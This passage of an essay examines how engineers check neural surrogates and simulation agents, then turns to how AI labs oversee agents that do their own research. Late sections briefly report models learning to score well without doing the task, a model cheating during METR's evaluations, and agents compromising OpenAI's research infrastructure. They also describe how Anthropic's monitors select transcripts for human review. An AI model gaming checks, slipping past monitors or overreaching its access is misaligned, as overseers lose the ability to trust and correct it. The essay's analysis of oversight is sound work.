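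Car surrogates have the same weaknesses. Researchers score them by dividing the size of the error over the whole surface by the size of the true pressures, so a surrogate that predicted zero pressure everywhere would score 1. In CarBench, a network called Transolver scored 0.15 on new cars when its training had included every body type. When Elrefaie and colleagues trained it only on estate cars and notchbacks (cars with a distinct boot) and tested it on fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail, it scored 0.49. The CFD program and the air speed were the same throughout. However, the training set without fastbacks had only 2,231 cars, and a network trained on 5,374 estates and fastbacks scored 0.17 on notchbacks, so some of the difference may come from the number of examples.

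*Measuring and Improving Transfer of Neural Surrogates for Vehicle Aerodynamics* (Nerrise, Busch and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder and more realistic case, in which the new cars come from a different simulation campaign. It applies five surrogates, trained on 436 simulations of variants of one notchback, to four other collections of simulations, most of which used a different CFD program or turbulence model. Transolver's pressure error on the notchback was 0.042. The table shows its error on the other collections, first with no further training and then after training on ten simulations of the new vehicles.

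| Vehicles | No new training | Further training on ten simulations | New network trained on the same ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production-style cars | 1.020 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Sport utility vehicles | 0.733 | 0.097 | 0.103 |
| Ahmed bodies (simplified research shapes) | 1.041 | 0.165 | 0.136 |
| Windsor bodies (simplified research shapes) | 0.794 | 0.255 | 0.427 |

On the production-style cars, the surrogate without further training did slightly worse than a prediction of zero pressure everywhere. Further training greatly reduced the error, but so did training a new network from scratch. Across all five surrogates, further training gave a lower error than a new network in only 17 of 40 comparisons of pressure or surface friction. Further training on the production-style cars also made Transolver worse at what it could already do, raising its error on the original notchback from 0.042 to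 0.350. Nerrise and colleagues reduced that to 0.096 with a method they devised, which mixes some of the old simulations into the new training.

An engineer who uses a surrogate therefore has to decide whether the new car is close enough to the training cars, much as NASA's teams decide whether one system is sufficiently similar to another. Comparing shapes is not enough, because the sport utility vehicles were closer in shape to the original notchback than the simplified bodies were, yet the earlier training was no more useful for them. The engineer also has to know which turbulence model and air speed produced the training data, and a coloured picture of pressures doesn't show either.

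Some quick checks still work without a solver. Where the air comes to rest at the nose of a car, its pressure exceeds that of the surrounding air by half the density times the square of the speed, or about 540 pascals at 30 metres per second. A surrogate that gives half this value is wrong. But much of a car's drag comes from the low pressure behind it, and there is no such simple formula for that.

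### From a written request to a result

An agent operates the solver rather than replacing it as a surrogate does. An agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to complete a task. Here the model is a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to write prose and code. It writes an instruction, an ordinary program carries it out, and the output is added to the text the model uses to produce its next instruction.

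*PDE-Agents* (Adhikari, Noorsumar and Jensen, 2026) describes such a system for heat flow. A user might ask what would happen if a part were aluminium instead of steel. One language model passes the request to another, which writes a settings file with the shape, material properties, mesh size, boundary conditions and time step. A conventional program then applies nine checks, which raise a warning if, for example, the mesh is very coarse or there are no boundary conditions. Standard software builds the mesh and solves the equations. If the run fails, the agent reads the error message, edits the settings and tries again. Another model compares the results and writes a summary.

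The solver is the most dependable part of this chain. Adhikari and colleagues ran it on increasingly fine meshes and found orders of convergence of 2.04 and 2.00, where theory predicts 2. The settings are harder to trust. The researchers invented three materials whose properties existed only in the system's own database. The agent scored a perfect 1.00 for using the right properties when it had the database, but 0.34 without it, because the model made up values. The nine checks would reject a negative conductivity, but an invented positive one can pass.

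Boundary conditions raise the same problem. A program can check that a beam has supports, but deciding whether they should be hinged or fixed takes more information. Hanson's engineers would look at the drawing of the joint. Zhang, Lao and colleagues (2026) tried to automate this too in *VFEAgent*. Their system takes a drawing and a written description and lists the structure's nodes, members, supports and loads. Its checks include whether the supports stop the whole structure from moving freely. It then writes a script for the finite element program Abaqus, runs it, and repairs it if it fails.

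The system scored 0.60 out of 1 for detecting the boundary conditions in the drawings, and the best general-purpose model scored 0.54. Yet in a separate test of the later stage, every script the system wrote ran to completion and produced a readable results file. The general-purpose models did worse there, but the typical failures the researchers list are easy to notice. The models described a whole structure without starting the calculation, used commands that don't exist, or deleted a part that the program needs to run. A misread support is harder to notice because the calculation can still finish normally.

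### What the success rates count

Researchers who build these agents often report how many runs finish. In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) gave their agent 50 simple structural tasks, three times each. It completed 92.7% of the runs when it could read the solver's error messages and rewrite its script, and 69.3% when it had only one attempt. A run counted as complete if it produced at least one picture. Two people also scored the results out of 4 without knowing which method had produced them. The more generous scorer's average was 3.59 with repairs and 2.74 without. If runs without a picture scored zero, the runs that produced one averaged nearly 4 with or without repairs, so repairs led to more pictures but did not improve their quality.

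Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering.ai*, went further and automated part of the framing. A user can ask for a lightweight, efficient drone wing, and a language model acting as chief engineer chooses which wing sections, speeds and angles to study. Other models handle airflow, noise, structure and optimisation. The system ran more than 400 configurations without a meshing or convergence failure, which Xu and colleagues present as "validating that the framework is trustworthy". But completing a run without trouble, as the analysis of Sleipner's walls did, neither validates the result nor fully verifies it.

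Shi and Zhang (2026), in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, compared specialised simulation agents with general coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, with no parts built for simulation. In the table, the general agent performed best of the four they tried.

| Test | Cases | Specialised system | General agent | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
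| FoamBench (airflow and other fluids) | 110 | 88.2% | 96.4% | Speeds and pressures close to a reference simulation |
| NL2FOAM (fluids) | 21 | 100% | 100% | The simulation runs |
| MCP-SIM (solids, heat and fluids) | 12 | 91.7% | 100% | The simulation runs |
| FEABench (several kinds of physics) | 15 | 33.3% | 33.3% | The requested number is within 10% of the reference |

Two of the four tests check only whether the simulation runs, and agents pass nearly all of their cases. Shi and Zhang found that most tests in the field are of this kind. On FoamBench, they saw scores differ by roughly 20 percentage points depending on whether a language model judged the run or a program compared the speeds and pressures with the reference. FEABench, which requires a correct number, has only 15 cases. Five successes in 15 are compatible with a true success rate from about 12% to 62%, so we can't infer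 from the result how often such agents would fail on an engineer's problems, but it does show that a good score on one test is weak evidence of a good score on another.

The advantage on FoamBench is less impressive than it looks. Shi and Zhang ran each configuration once and copied the specialised system's score from its own publication, where it had used an older language model, so part of the gap may come from the newer model. FoamBench's creators also adapted its cases from the official tutorials for OpenFOAM, the program the agents had to operate. The agent solved 96.4% of the cases when it had to read the relevant tutorial first and 80.9% without tutorials. Solving a case with its tutorial at hand is closer to adapting a worked example than to designing a new pump.

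Shi and Zhang report that agents sometimes copied every setting from a tutorial and missed a boundary condition that the written request implied. Similarly, MacLeod's students tended to repeat the previous year's answers when he changed the supports or the loading.

In the repair experiments, the agent succeeded in 71.8% of the FoamBench cases when limited to two commands per case, usually one to build the mesh and one to solve, and in 96.4% when allowed up to ten. Telling it to review its own work before running the solver made no difference. The agent improves mainly because the solver reports errors. But a solver reports no error when a beam has the wrong end conditions, so repeated attempts give the agent no reason to correct them.

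### Four changes in a file of loads

The closest study of an agent in an engineering office comes from GKN Aerospace, which makes jet engine parts in Sweden. *DUCTILE* (Pradas-Gómez, Brahma and Isaksson, 2026) used a strength check on the structure at the rear of an engine's turbine. The engine's manufacturer supplies the loads, and GKN's engineers process them before a finite element run. For the trial, the researchers prepared a new set of loads that differed from the previous delivery in four ways.

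| Change | What an ordinary script would do |
|---|---|
| A different file format | Stop, because it cannot read the file |
| Imperial units instead of metric | Continue with wrong loads |
| Connection points named "left" and "right" instead of "port" and "starboard" | Cause the later finite element run to fail |
| A correction that multiplies one component of force by 1.04 | Continue with wrong loads |

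If a script read pounds of force as newtons, the loads would be about 4.4 times too small. The missing correction would change one force by only 4%, too little for a rough estimate to reveal. The agent handled both the units and the correction. It read the task description and the company's written procedure, found all four changes, proposed a plan, and wrote a script that passed the loads to GKN's own processing tool. The language model did none of the strength calculations.

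The researchers then ran the agent ten more times on the same task, and it was correct every time. Pradas-Gómez and colleagues borrow a formula from aerospace materials testing, by which ten successes in a row show with 95% confidence only that the agent succeeds at least 74% of the time. Showing 90% would take 29 in a row, and showing 99% would take 299. All ten runs used the same four changes, so they give little evidence of how the agent would handle a different one. The agent also did not have to find the correction factor, because the task description stated it.

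Two GKN engineers used the agent differently. One, who was familiar with such tools, approved the agent's seven-step plan, let it finish, and then inspected the script and the output. The other, who had not worked with agents, had it do one step at a time and checked each result before requesting the next. Both ended up with the same correct files.

The trial tested the agent more than the supervision. The agent made no mistake in either session, so we can't tell which of the engineers would have caught one. The researchers could have tested this by altering the agent's script so that it skipped the unit conversion, then comparing how many engineers noticed under each way of working.

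The task also left out the choices on which the relocation claim rests. The geometry, mesh and method of analysis stayed as they were, and Pradas-Gómez and colleagues say that their work does not cover shaping or meshing a part. The system also needed written procedures, and GKN's had gaps that experienced engineers had been filling from memory, so the researchers had to add the missing steps while they built it. This turned some tacit knowledge into text, as Vincenti's engineers did with the feel of a good aircraft, but it required people who already had the knowledge.

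### Dexterity and judgment

Pradas-Gómez and colleagues expect the agent to take over dexterity, their term for skill with particular programs, data formats and commands. Judgment, they say, must stay with the engineer, who has to know whether a result makes physical sense, whether the method is appropriate and whether the output meets the requirements for certification. They think the real danger is that companies will stop paying for engineers to develop judgment. Pradas-Gómez works for GKN, so this warning comes from inside the industry.

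The distinction works well for the loads file, since converting a file format requires no engineering judgment and automating it gives the engineer more time for the turbine. It works less well for the simulation agents, which already choose turbulence models and supports. These choices look like dexterity because they are entered in a settings file, but a wrong one can make the result useless. A company that hands over everything an agent can type will therefore also hand over some judgment.

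People also probably can't acquire the judgment without any of the dexterity. Silman credited his eye for reinforcement to filling pages with moment distribution. White and Hanson's students managed with much less of that work. But an engineer who has converted a few hundred loads probably knows how large a normal one is, and would be suspicious if every force in a new file were a quarter of the usual size. Someone who has only approved the agent's conversions may not have that sense. Prevatt's worry about engineers who see only pieces of a project also applies, since approving a finished file is a very small piece.

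Silman, the students and the BMW engineers who weakened the door pillar all expected a result and then found out whether they were right. Before an agent runs a simulation, the engineer could write down the expected total load and sag, and the software could hide the result until this was done. A graduate who did this for every run might learn faster than Silman did, because the answers would come in minutes. Nobody has yet tested this with simulation agents.

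Pradas-Gómez and colleagues regard the cautious engineer as evidence that supervision and learning can go together, since that engineer came to understand the task one step at a time. They did not test what either engineer had learned. The cautious engineer, who checked every step, was also new to agents, while the experienced one delegated. Two people are too few to show a trend, but engineers may well check less as they see more correct runs, just as people stop investigating alarms that are nearly always false. The researchers add that constant supervision can be exhausting. They point to software engineers who now spend their days checking an agent's work and have lost the pleasure of solving small problems themselves.

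A company could measure the effect on engineers' judgment by randomly assigning its new graduates to three groups for a year. One group would set up simulations themselves, another would approve an agent's finished work, and the third would estimate each result before the agent ran. At the end of the year, all three groups would review the same models, some with a hinged support entered as fixed or pounds entered as newtons. Without such a test, managers will see only the output, and at GKN the engineer who checked every step produced files identical to those of the engineer who delegated.

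## Overseeing AI that does research

The companies that build the language models inside such agents also use them for their own research, and they divide the work much as Pradas-Gómez and colleagues do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's model, Claude, can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are better, for now, at choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. This parallels the claim that engineering judgment has been relocated, though the parallel is an inference, because Anthropic doesn't mention engineers or simulation. It also raises the same questions about whether the remaining work needs judgment, whether the researchers have it, and how new ones will acquire it.

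### What the laboratories report

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since it measures lines of code.

Reviewing the code has become a bottleneck. If reading a colleague's daily output used to take an hour, reading eight times as much with the same care takes a full working day. Anthropic now also has Claude review every change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Its engineers had missed those bugs, so the estimate doesn't show how well Claude finds its own mistakes. A reviewer that shares the author's assumptions is a weak check. The frozen-rotor simulations of the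 blood pump shared an assumption, and they all missed the same flow.

Anthropic also tried to measure research judgment. It found 129 moments, between January and March 2026, when a researcher working with Claude took a detour that delayed the investigation. It showed several models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge favored the best November 2025 model in 51% of cases and the best April 2026 model in 64%.

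These were moments when the researcher's choice had room for improvement. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the newest model's true win rates are 64% at the first kind of moment and 20% at the second, it would beat researchers more than half the time only if they chose poorly at more than about two thirds of all moments.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. By mid-August, agents in the research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but very little of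 what they wrote was high-level planning.

Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. That share is better evidence about judgment than the amount of code is, because it shows people correcting the work. But OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably the ones where a reviewer needs judgment most.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* measured the change on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 the model "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August, and that no work Anthropic measured had reached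 AL5.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The index also doesn't measure how good the supervision is. The GKN engineer who let the agent finish and then inspected its script would count as supervising, and presumably so would someone who approved the files without opening them.

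The newest figures come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises the findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of standard tests had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, though people remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants. Staff with access to the best unreleased model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

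The newer productivity figure deserves little weight because it comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) itself criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

The growth figure is better evidence, but outsiders can't check the explanation for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but accepted that redacting them makes METR's work harder to check. He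 also said METR concluded that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Readers who want to know whether the models crossed it have to trust one organisation or the other. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, an earlier workshop report from Georgetown University, said that evidence on this subject depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies.

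### Two papers that the experts rejected

Most of these figures count work done. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also do some of the judging that people have kept. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for the language model and extra computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The design is close to a blind round robin, because the agent couldn't look up the answer, but the result is judged by an expert's opinion instead of against a measurement.

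The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired machines that kept crashing and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who answered a question beforehand about whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, nine had expected them to. Yet the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

One agent was asked how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data, the same problem the car surrogates had. The agent tested a few of the model's internal signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no internal signal would work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The other agent, whose question concerned the characters that language models adopt, planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. Both began with ideas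 close to the original authors' and dropped them after tests on small, hand-picked or artificial data. Both finished with more than half of their language model budget unspent.

The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own review tool never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. The AI reviews included many of the objections that the experts later made, but also so many minor ones that the agents treated them all alike. The agents narrowed their claims and added caveats without reconsidering their data or methods. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing tools. Since both papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether the AI reviewers recognised quality or would have rejected any paper they were given.

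Two papers are a small sample, and the graders were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, they had spent months answering the questions in their own way, and they were coauthors of the study. But the AI reviewers criticised many of the same things, and both papers ran over the conference's page limit. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions. A more serious limitation is the age of the models tested, since METR's November assessment covered newer ones that Anthropic had not released.

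Agents do far better when somebody has already turned the judgment into a score. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The scale ran from zero, the result with the weak supervisor, to 100%, the result when the strong model learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% in 800 combined hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

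Anthropic argues that weak research taste may not hold agents back much, because most progress in AI is incremental, with researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories depends on open-ended questions. Anthropic could be right about the pace of progress, but somebody still has to see what broke, and an automatic score reveals only the failures its author thought to check for.

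### Whether the people keep the skill

The best evidence on how AI assistance affects skill comes from programming and medicine, not from research or engineering design. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly early-career programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished the learning task about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

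Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain things scored 65% or more on average, while those who handed over the coding scored below 40%. People chose how to use it themselves, so the better learners may have been more curious to begin with, as William was with GROWLTIGER. Still, the pattern fits Hanson's success in teaching students to explain why an answer was reasonable.

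That experiment concerned people acquiring a skill, whereas *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. The researchers compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

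The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. This observational study did not randomly assign the doctors, the patients in the two periods were different people, and workload or other conditions at the centres may also have changed. Even so, it is a more direct sign of erosion than anything in the engineering literature, because it compares the same doctors at the same task before and after the tool was introduced.

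The laboratories' own accounts suggest how researchers might lose practice. Anthropic says its staff usually start by fixing problems that others have specified, then design their own approaches to a goal, and at the most senior level decide which problems are worth solving. Agents are taking over the work in the same order, so someone who starts today may never do the tasks from which senior staff learned, much as drafting software removed a route into design. One employee had not written code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

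Colleagues may also teach one another less. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold sessions to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them because the agents were so good at troubleshooting. This saves time, but people probably also learned from each other in these sessions how experiments go wrong.

Supervisors also change their habits as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with its models. According to a summary by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, new users of its coding agent let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to watch for trouble instead of reading every step, as senior engineers do when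 they glance at a drawing. The figures don't show whether they interrupted the right runs.

The anthropologist Messeri and the psychologist Crockett (2024) argue in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that scientists who rely on AI may not notice what they are missing. A tool that predicts well can make researchers believe they understand a phenomenon better than they do. They may think they have explored every hypothesis when they have explored only those the tool can test. They may also think the tool is objective, although its training data and its makers' choices give it a standpoint. Boeing risked the mistake about hypotheses when it tested only wings that had done well in CFD, though that comparison is an inference. Messeri and Crockett base their argument on earlier research into how people think, and did not measure how often scientists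 fall for these illusions.

### Simulation and research agents compared

Experience with simulation applies to AI that does research only as far as the two are alike. They differ in at least four ways that matter to a supervisor.

| | Engineering simulation | AI that does research | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside check | Wind tunnels, crash tests, load tests | Automatic scores for some tasks, expert opinion for others | Kirgis and colleagues contrast scored and open-ended tasks; the link to physical tests is inferred |
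| Same request twice | Practically the same answer | Possibly a different answer | Pradas-Gómez and colleagues apply a rule from materials testing to an agent's runs |
| Errors | Unconnected with the check | Sometimes fitted to the check | Inferred |
| Time to adapt | Decades | Months | Prevatt presents AI as continuing the effects of codes and software; the contrast in speed is inferred |

AI research does have measurements, such as timing a program to see whether it runs faster, and they often cost less than crashing a car. But agents test ideas on small models, and the results may not hold for large ones, as happened with the method for supervising a stronger model. Scale models in wind tunnels raise the same problem, though engineers can calculate the Reynolds number to learn how far the test is from flight. Measurements also can't determine when to abandon an approach or whether the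 evidence is good enough to publish, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed at those judgments.

Repeatability helps anyone trying to learn how a tool behaves. When William put the column back and the forces returned, he could be sure that the column was responsible. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so a change in its work may not be caused by a change in the request. Supervisors therefore need many runs. By the rule that Pradas-Gómez and colleagues used, showing a 90% success rate takes 29 successes in a row. If each run cost as much as one of Kirgis and colleagues' projects, the language model alone could cost up to $87,000, and experts would have to grade 29 papers.

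A language model may be obsolete before its users learn where it fails. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Engineers learned where the k-epsilon turbulence model fails because it stayed the same while they used it. A new language model may share its predecessor's weaknesses or have others, so experience with the old model is a less reliable guide to the new one.

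The greatest difference is that the way an AI's work is checked can affect the errors it makes. If a floor is missing from the loads in a finite element model, the reactions will be too small whether or not the engineer adds them up. But developers often train language models by rewarding outputs that score well, so a model can learn to get the score without doing the task. METR's June 2026 estimates of how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol can complete depend on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated.

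Repeated attempts can get a wrong answer past a check without any cheating. Suppose a check misses one wrong answer in ten, and an agent that produces only wrong answers can try ten times and submit the first that passes. If the attempts are independent, a wrong answer gets through with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Engineers do the same when they coarsen a mesh until the peak stress falls below the limit. The organisers of the FDA's studies avoided the problem by keeping their measurements secret, and a supervisor could also hide some checks from the agent.

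Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no significant cheating of this kind. The agents started with attractive claims and gave them up when the results were negative. One agent found a statistical error behind a result that seemed to overturn its main conclusion. So a supervisor can't assume that every output is an attempt to pass, or that none is.

Unlike a solver, an agent also acts on the computers around it. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service it used for training. At Anthropic, an automatic monitor checks every agent action before it happens, and a second system checks the records afterwards. The second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, or one to two in every thousand. People see about 50 a week, or roughly one in every one to two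 million transcripts. Those 50 may be the right ones, but software chooses them, so reviewers can't apply their judgment to problems the software fails to flag.

Engineers also had time to check their simulations. BMW spent about twenty years comparing its simulations with physical crashes before an authority accepted some of them as equivalent. At Anthropic, the share of AI research that Claude leads went from under 1% to 26% in six months. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that can build its own successor less than a year away. That extrapolation is weak because it rests on a trend only about a year old, but even a much slower pace would leave little time to learn from mistakes.

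Speed also affects who is available to check. In the imagined office, the older engineers had learned by hand and covered for the younger ones for twenty years. Most senior AI researchers likewise learned before agents existed, and the laboratories now draw on that judgment, so good results today are weak evidence that the next group is acquiring it. A year-long trial with new graduates would suit simulation agents, but in AI research the tools and the jobs might change before it ended.

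Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose that laboratories track whether their ability to oversee the work keeps pace with automation. A quicker test would be to plant errors in the results that agents return to researchers and count how many the researchers catch. Hanson and Brophy gave up a similar idea because a reviewer needs days to learn a project's background. Researchers directing a project already know its background, so a laboratory could run the test in a week. It could also compare researchers who still write and run some experiments themselves with those who have stopped.
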